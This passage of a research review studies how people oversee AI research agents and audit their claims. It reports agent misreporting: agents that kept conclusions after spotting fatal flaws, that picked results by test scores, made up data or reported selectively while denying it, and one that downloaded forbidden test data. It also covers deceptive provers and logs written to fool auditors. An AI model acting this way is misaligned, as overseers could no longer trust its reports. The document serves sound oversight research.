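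The study therefore leaves open whether these explanations draw on the cue. Its standard is difficult to meet even with a planted cue and a model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. People outside the leading laboratories can't inspect the internal activity of the models that run most recipe searches.

### Mechanisms that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can report its results accurately and believe its own explanation, yet still be wrong about the cause. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found examples in a physics task where the agents had themselves produced evidence that contradicted their explanations.

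The agents worked with a simulated light detector in ice. They had to find a feature of the photons' arrival times that distinguishes muons from electrons. One such feature is the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons. Agents could run the simulation with particles passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector. Eulig studied 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two older Gemini models.

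In 4 of the Claude runs and 3 of the Gemini runs, the agent's result held in the conditions it cited as evidence. But the agent then defended the result with physics that its own data contradicted, or claimed that a pattern held at distances where its data showed otherwise.

In run 19, Eulig planted in the instructions the false statement that electrons produce a larger share of early photons. The agent tested the statement and correctly rejected it. It then chose a different feature, the spread of the arrival times, and explained that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, so the feature barely separated them at that distance, though it did at 20 and 25 metres, as the agent had reported.

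The agent also dismissed the share of early photons as unreliable, although in the same table that share was higher for muons at all three distances. The agent had carefully tested someone else's false claim, but it didn't check its own explanation against numbers it had already calculated.

Eulig assumes that the agents actually reasoned the way they described, but does not test this. The study is small, and one person classified the runs. Eulig presents the study as proof that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how often it occurs.

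#### Asking the explanation for a prediction

Eulig proposes checking the agent's explanation by using it to predict the result in a condition the agent did not cite as support. In four of the seven cases the prediction failed, and the agent's own files already contained the data needed to show this. The other three agents had measured early light in a way that also depended on the number of photons, and exposing that mistake took someone who already knew the right measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new runs. Passing both checks also doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

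In a search for recipes, the agent could use its explanation to make a prediction and write it down before another training run starts. For example, it might predict that correcting the mistakes in the long solutions would preserve the gain.

Asking an agent to criticise itself is less dependable. When Eulig required agents to write a section on what could be wrong, none of five Claude runs had the problem, compared with three of five without the requirement. The Claude runs avoided it partly because most of them switched to features such as the number of photons and offered no physical explanation. Both Gemini runs with the requirement still had the problem.

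Fei and colleagues found that research agents often identify a serious flaw in their own work and report their conclusion anyway. A judging agent found this behavior in 82.5% of the 800 runs. In one case, the agent noticed that its baseline was broken and could have fixed it with one line of code, but it left the baseline as it was and opened its abstract with the faulty comparison. The judge also classed 43.8% of the runs as containing a success for the wrong reason. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the experts found flaws in reasoning harder to classify than mismatches between a report and its files.

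The software that runs the agent could easily prevent some of this by refusing a report until the agent has either fixed the flaw it named or withdrawn the claim that depends on it. That would not help when the agent has overlooked an alternative explanation, or when its repair works but its diagnosis is wrong, as with the simulated organisms.

### Training agents to be legible

The weak-to-strong researchers suggested training agents to keep their work legible. This idea has a precedent in prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed in 2021. A powerful model, the prover, tries to persuade a weaker model, the verifier, to accept an answer. The verifier learns to accept only correct answers. If it learns well, the prover's best strategy is to give correct answers with arguments that the verifier can check.

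OpenAI researchers tried this with language models in 2024, using school arithmetic problems. Training rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution and became harder to fool. Over successive rounds, people with little time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, but that model's solutions were harder for people to check.

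Judging an explanation by a reader's approval may reward persuasive writing, whether or not it is true. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes earlier work in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model's behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, training a model on human approval made people 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to accept its wrong answers, while its accuracy did not improve. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in a chain of thought may teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

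Prover–verifier games partly address the objection, because the sneaky prover exposes the verifier to persuasive falsehoods during training. But the verifier can learn from them only because someone knows the correct answers. The OpenAI experiment also confirmed the danger, since people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as it learned to deceive.

Unlike an arithmetic problem, an explanation of why a recipe won has no correct answer to check it against unless someone runs the experiments. A verifier trained without those results could learn to recognise a clear and coherent explanation, but the mistaken explanation of the 318 is already clear and coherent. Rewarding an agent when its explanation correctly predicts the results of new training runs could get around this. Good prose would be much less likely to earn that reward, but every reward would take computing time,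 so the method might be practical only for very small models.

Training could also reward agents for linking their statements to actions. In Open-Endedness Bench, an agent that fills its notes with hypotheses gains nothing until it tests them. Shi and colleagues designed the scores to resist such padding, but haven't tried them on agents trained or instructed to score well. Scoring one run also took a median of 652 calls to a language model, which they consider too many for a training reward.

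Legibility training is therefore most promising for making a method or calculation easier to follow, and the arithmetic experiment is direct evidence for this. The experiment gives little reason to expect that agents trained this way would identify causes more accurately.

### Explanations built from the log

People can have other software write the explanation from the log instead of asking the agent to explain itself. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, first producing a structured report of every step and then a short account in ordinary language.

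The software first breaks the agent's goal into separate requirements. After each step, it records whether the agent behaves as though it has met a requirement, and what evidence the agent has. It separates outside evidence, such as the output of a test, from the agent's own notes. A language model proposes these entries, and each claim that the agent has met a requirement must point to a specific place in the log. A program rejects entries without valid support. Another language model then writes the account from these records and includes any mismatch between what the agent did and the evidence it had.

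Both people and language models judged these accounts more complete and more faithful to the log than those from a language model simply asked to explain the log. The tests covered two benchmarks and three kinds of agent. Readers can also trace an entry back to the log, which they can't always do with an agent's summary.

In the arithmetic example, one requirement might be to find out whether long solutions contain more mistakes. If the agent deletes them without opening any, the report will show that it had no outside evidence. But if the agent had written in its notes that long solutions are error-prone, the software would label the deletion "self grounded" and count it as consistent with the available evidence. A reader would have to know that this label can mean the agent relied on its own guess. Open-Endedness Bench is stricter because it accepts only the result of an action as support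 for a statement.

Building the explanation from the log mainly makes the report more accurate. It can't recover a reason that the agent never wrote down or establish what raised the score. Vineis and colleagues don't try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

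## Whether reviewers can notice a bad winner

Suppose a search ran 2,000 trials, and a reviewer has an afternoon to decide whether to use the winner in a much larger training run. The reviewer will probably read the summary, look through the code changes and check a few entries in the log.

There doesn't seem to be any direct study of how often reviewers notice a recipe that won by luck or for the wrong reason. Such a study would give people winning recipes, some known to be bad, and count how many bad ones they caught and how many good ones they rejected. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on research papers written by agents, and on people checking other work by agents.

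### Swapping the test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that do research and write papers about it without human help. They invented a task that the language models inside these systems could not have seen before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to train models to predict the labels.

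One of the experiments tested whether the systems use test scores to choose their results. Each system produces several candidates, and a built-in reward function selects the one to develop further or report. Researchers normally choose by training and validation scores and leave the test set until the end, for the same reason that a team keeps a held-out suite.

Luo and colleagues took five finished candidates from each of 20 projects, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They repeated each choice ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same candidates with either set.

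| Candidate the system picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Its reported candidate's score will therefore tend to be too high, and a paper about that candidate alone would not reveal the other four. Karpathy's autoresearch also chooses by the score it reports, but it does so openly, so readers are misled only if they treat the winning score as a held-out result.

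Some of the other problems would have been easier to notice with the right background knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it made up, and its papers did not always mention this. Anyone who knew about the wrong labels would have rejected those scores, but they would have looked like success on an easy task to anyone who didn't.

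#### Detection with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Given only each project's paper, the model classified 51.4% of projects correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 74.0% correctly.

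| Flaw | Flawed projects flagged, paper only | Sound projects flagged, paper only | Flawed projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting of test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

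Selective reporting is the flaw most similar to a recipe winning by luck. With the logs and code, the model caught twice the share of selective reporting cases, but it did not raise fewer false alarms.

No people took part in this test, so it isn't evidence about human reviewers. Each prompt also named the flaw to look for and gave rules for recognising it, which is help that a reviewer of a recipe lacks. Some flaws were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

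### What a warning is worth

Half of the projects in that test were flawed. If bad winners are much rarer than that, most of a detector's warnings will be wrong. Suppose 5% of winning recipes are flawed, and a check performs as Gemini did on selective reporting with the logs and code. Then

share of warnings that are right = (0.05 × 0.67) / (0.05 × 0.67 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.12.

Out of 1,000 winners, the check would flag about 34 of the 50 flawed ones and 257 of the 950 sound ones. A recipe that passed would have a 2.3% chance of being flawed, down from 5%. If the reviewer had only the paper, about 6% of warnings would be right, barely above the 5% of all winners that are flawed.

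Such a check is too unreliable to justify rejecting a recipe, but it could help a team decide which recipes to examine first. It flags 29% of winners, including two thirds of the flawed ones. A second, equally good check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's, because about 24% of the recipes that both flagged would then be flawed. Two copies of one model reading the same log are unlikely to be independent, though.

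When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more flaws. In this example, a check that catches 67% of flawed winners can wrongly flag at most 3.5% of sound ones if at least half of its warnings are to be right.

Recent automated auditors differ widely in this respect. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested one on scientific code. When it judged each piece of code against the whole research problem, it flagged 87.7% of the defective pieces and 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some pieces because a single step did not solve the entire problem. If 5% of the pieces were defective, only about 6% of those it flagged would be defective.

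The auditors in *ReproBridge* (2026) did far better. They looked for cases where an agent trying to reproduce a result from a machine-learning paper had reached a matching number in an invalid way. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones, or 4.8%, almost the same rate as in the example. The Codex auditor caught 31 of these and wrongly flagged only 4 of the 779 valid outcomes, so 89% of its warnings were right. A Claude auditor also raised 4 false alarms but caught 24. The narrower question probably helped, because a record of what the agent ran can often show whether it obtained a number properly, but usually can't show why a recipe scored well.

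#### Newer auditors

No study appears to have repeated Luo and colleagues' experiment on newer systems, but *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a related one with much stronger auditors. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that stores each query, result and version of the code in an organised record. The researchers altered 25 of 50 claims from one of its projects to make the results look better, then asked an auditor to find the altered ones.

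The auditor's score is F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its warnings that were right. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The lower score means it missed most of the altered claims.

The same model did less well with the logs of two other research agents, partly because the evidence was harder to find. In one case, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors who had the chance to notice this missed it, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In a recipe search, a reader would need this warning to realise that the winning score is too high.

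An auditor can find an altered claim by comparing the report with the log. But if a recipe wins because of a quirk in the grading program and the report describes the trial accurately, the report and the log will agree. The near-perfect score therefore shows that current models can check whether a report matches its log, which is only part of reviewing a recipe. An agent that wanted to hide a flaw could also write misleading logs, and none of these tests accounted for that.

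The choice of auditor can also change the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two models judge the same 30 agent-written papers with the same instructions and rubric. The second model passed twice as many papers as the first, though the two largely agreed on which companies' agents did better. A pass from either model is hard to interpret without knowing how strict that model is.

### An hour with the code

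Queen and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to a human review of a recipe. An agent had built a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins. The researchers generated a paper about the project and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the project's full record and an audit agent that could search it and answer questions.

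| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people who had only the paper and code found just one inserted error between them. They reported 21 problems, some of which may have been real flaws that the researchers hadn't planted. An hour was evidently not enough to compare a paper with unfamiliar code.

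The other group did much better, but each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. That group also had both the record and the agent, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Queen and colleagues built the system they were testing and call the study preliminary.

The participants didn't simply accept the audit agent's claims. One challenged a supposed numerical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. Another audit found a real flaw that nobody had planted. The research agent had been using predictions from a file of held-out test data, which it had downloaded despite instructions to avoid it. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers restored the project to the round before it, blocked the source and reran the later rounds.

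That could have become a bad winner, but a review caught it. It was unusually easy to confirm because the download was in the record. The inserted errors were also places where the paper misdescribed the work. The experiment did not ask anyone to find a model that was described correctly but had scored well through a shortcut.

### Experts who already know the question

Reviewers may do better if they know the subject very well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had researchers who had written those papers review the agents' work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

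The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which data a convincing test would need. They also knew an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two papers, both bad, so it can't show how well experts separate good work from bad. But it does suggest that an expert can recognise a weak experiment even when the engineering is competent. Someone reviewing an agent's recipe for a new task may have no comparable experience, because no person has worked on that recipe.

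Language models had reviewed the same papers during the project and raised many of the same objections. But they listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft, although it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Since there was no good paper for comparison, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

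Ordinary peer review is a weaker safeguard than this. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

#### Sound analyses, selected results

An expert may find nothing wrong with a report if the flaw is in how it was selected. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data on questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology, and often reached opposite conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. Yet 78% of the reports satisfied a majority of the human experts who reviewed them, and 86% passed AI review. Most of the analyses were defensible individually, but a reader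 would have needed to see the alternatives to know how much the conclusion depended on the method.

Newer models are still strongly selective in the results they report in some settings. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an experiment on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. A single test fixed in advance would have given a statistically significant result 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Picking the best of about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively, would give the same rates. The agents sometimes selected results while claiming that they had not.

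The proposed remedy is to run the agent repeatedly, estimate how strongly it selects, and correct the reported significance accordingly. Nobody has to judge whether the analysis was sensible, but the agent must accurately report which analyses it ran.

A reviewer of a recipe can make a simpler correction by estimating how much luck alone would raise the top score. The reviewer needs to know the number of trials and how noisy the scores are, but doesn't need to understand any of the changes. A reviewer who receives only the winning recipe and its rationale can't make this estimate.

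### Explanations that raise confidence

People who oversee agents rely heavily on summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full reviews. To measure how much a reader could learn from an agent's report alone, they had a language model try to reconstruct from each report what types of action the agent had taken, and how many of each. The model's average F1 was only 0.20.

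The reports were about equally incomplete whether or not developers later had to correct the agent's code. An incomplete report is therefore normal, and a reviewer can't treat it as a sign that something went wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to design a better account of the work done by an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In their first study, people worked with the agent's ordinary step-by-step record. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket. Only half of the people affected noticed the guess.

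The researchers then compared three shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this reasoning, because an agent can take sensible steps in a sensible order and still misread a price.

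For the final study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
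| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, although the uncertainty range for that effect only just excludes zero. Green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the display showed one whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement.

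Participants could also use the web, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Reviewers can't repeat a search of 2,000 trials in an afternoon, so they have more reason to rely on the account of it. The study tested descriptions of an agent's steps, not explanations of why something worked, but a list of plausible rationales could easily have the same effect.

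In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described a similar danger for science as a whole, arguing that AI tools can give researchers "illusions of understanding". Researchers may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, or that they have considered every hypothesis when they have considered only those that suit the tools. They may also believe that a tool's output reflects no particular standpoint. The article doesn't test these claims experimentally, but the second illusion fits recipe search well. A log of 2,000 trials looks exhaustive, even if every trial varied the learning rate or the architecture and none compared two sources of data.

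### Checks that need no understanding

Reviewers can catch many lucky winners without reading the rationale, by retesting with fresh seeds on a held-out suite. They can also calculate the error rates of such a test, which nobody can do for a person reading a summary. In the arithmetic example, suppose they train each recipe with 20 new seeds and approve the new one if its average is at least 2.5 problems higher. With a standard deviation of 4 problems between seeds, a useless change would pass about 2.5% of the time, and one that truly adds 5 problems would pass about 98% of the time.

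After a rejection, the agent usually searches again, and the next winner needs a new held-out suite. A team that expects many rounds should set aside several suites.

Someone other than the original agent should also rerun the recipe from the recorded files. If another agent does this, it is safer not to show it the claimed score. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a study in which agents tried to reproduce published results. When some of the materials were missing, agents that had the paper sometimes returned the number printed in it.

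These checks rarely expose a shortcut, because a reviewer has to guess what the shortcut might be. Even the designers of the weak-to-strong tasks failed to do this.

### Finding the right test

A reviewer can start by reading individual answers. Suppose the new arithmetic model solves 40 problems that the old one missed and misses 22 that the old one solved, for the net gain of 18. The reviewer reads ten of the 40, with both models' answers side by side. If half of the 40 were gained only by putting the number on the last line, the sample will almost certainly include several of them, and the old model's answers to those problems will contain the right number in the wrong place. If only 4 of the 40 were gained this way, the chance of seeing at least one is still about 70%.

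This takes perhaps half an hour and requires no theory of how the recipe works. But it reveals only shortcuts that show up in the answers. If the model has learned to add whenever it reads "altogether", its answers to the textbook's problems will be correct. To catch that, a reviewer must suspect the word and write problems that use it but require subtraction. A search like Karpathy's scores the probability of ordinary text, so reviewers have no right and wrong answers to compare.

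Language models could help by suggesting possible shortcuts. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were good at raising objections but bad at ranking them, so a person would still have to decide which objections are worth testing. That person needs to know the data, the grader and the purpose of the model, but may not need to understand every change in the recipe.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so it helps if someone can correct them. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML had an initiative to reproduce papers with AI's help. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing*, some authors confirmed the problems it found and corrected their papers. But in one case the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. When an agent has designed a recipe, there may be no author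 who knows it well enough to point out such a mistake.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, to show that they understand it. The programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video suits a proof, because someone who can explain each step has explained why the result is true. But a researcher could explain every line of a training recipe and still be wrong about why it won. For recipes, a conference or laboratory could ask the researcher to name a change that should make the gain disappear, and have the reviewers run it.
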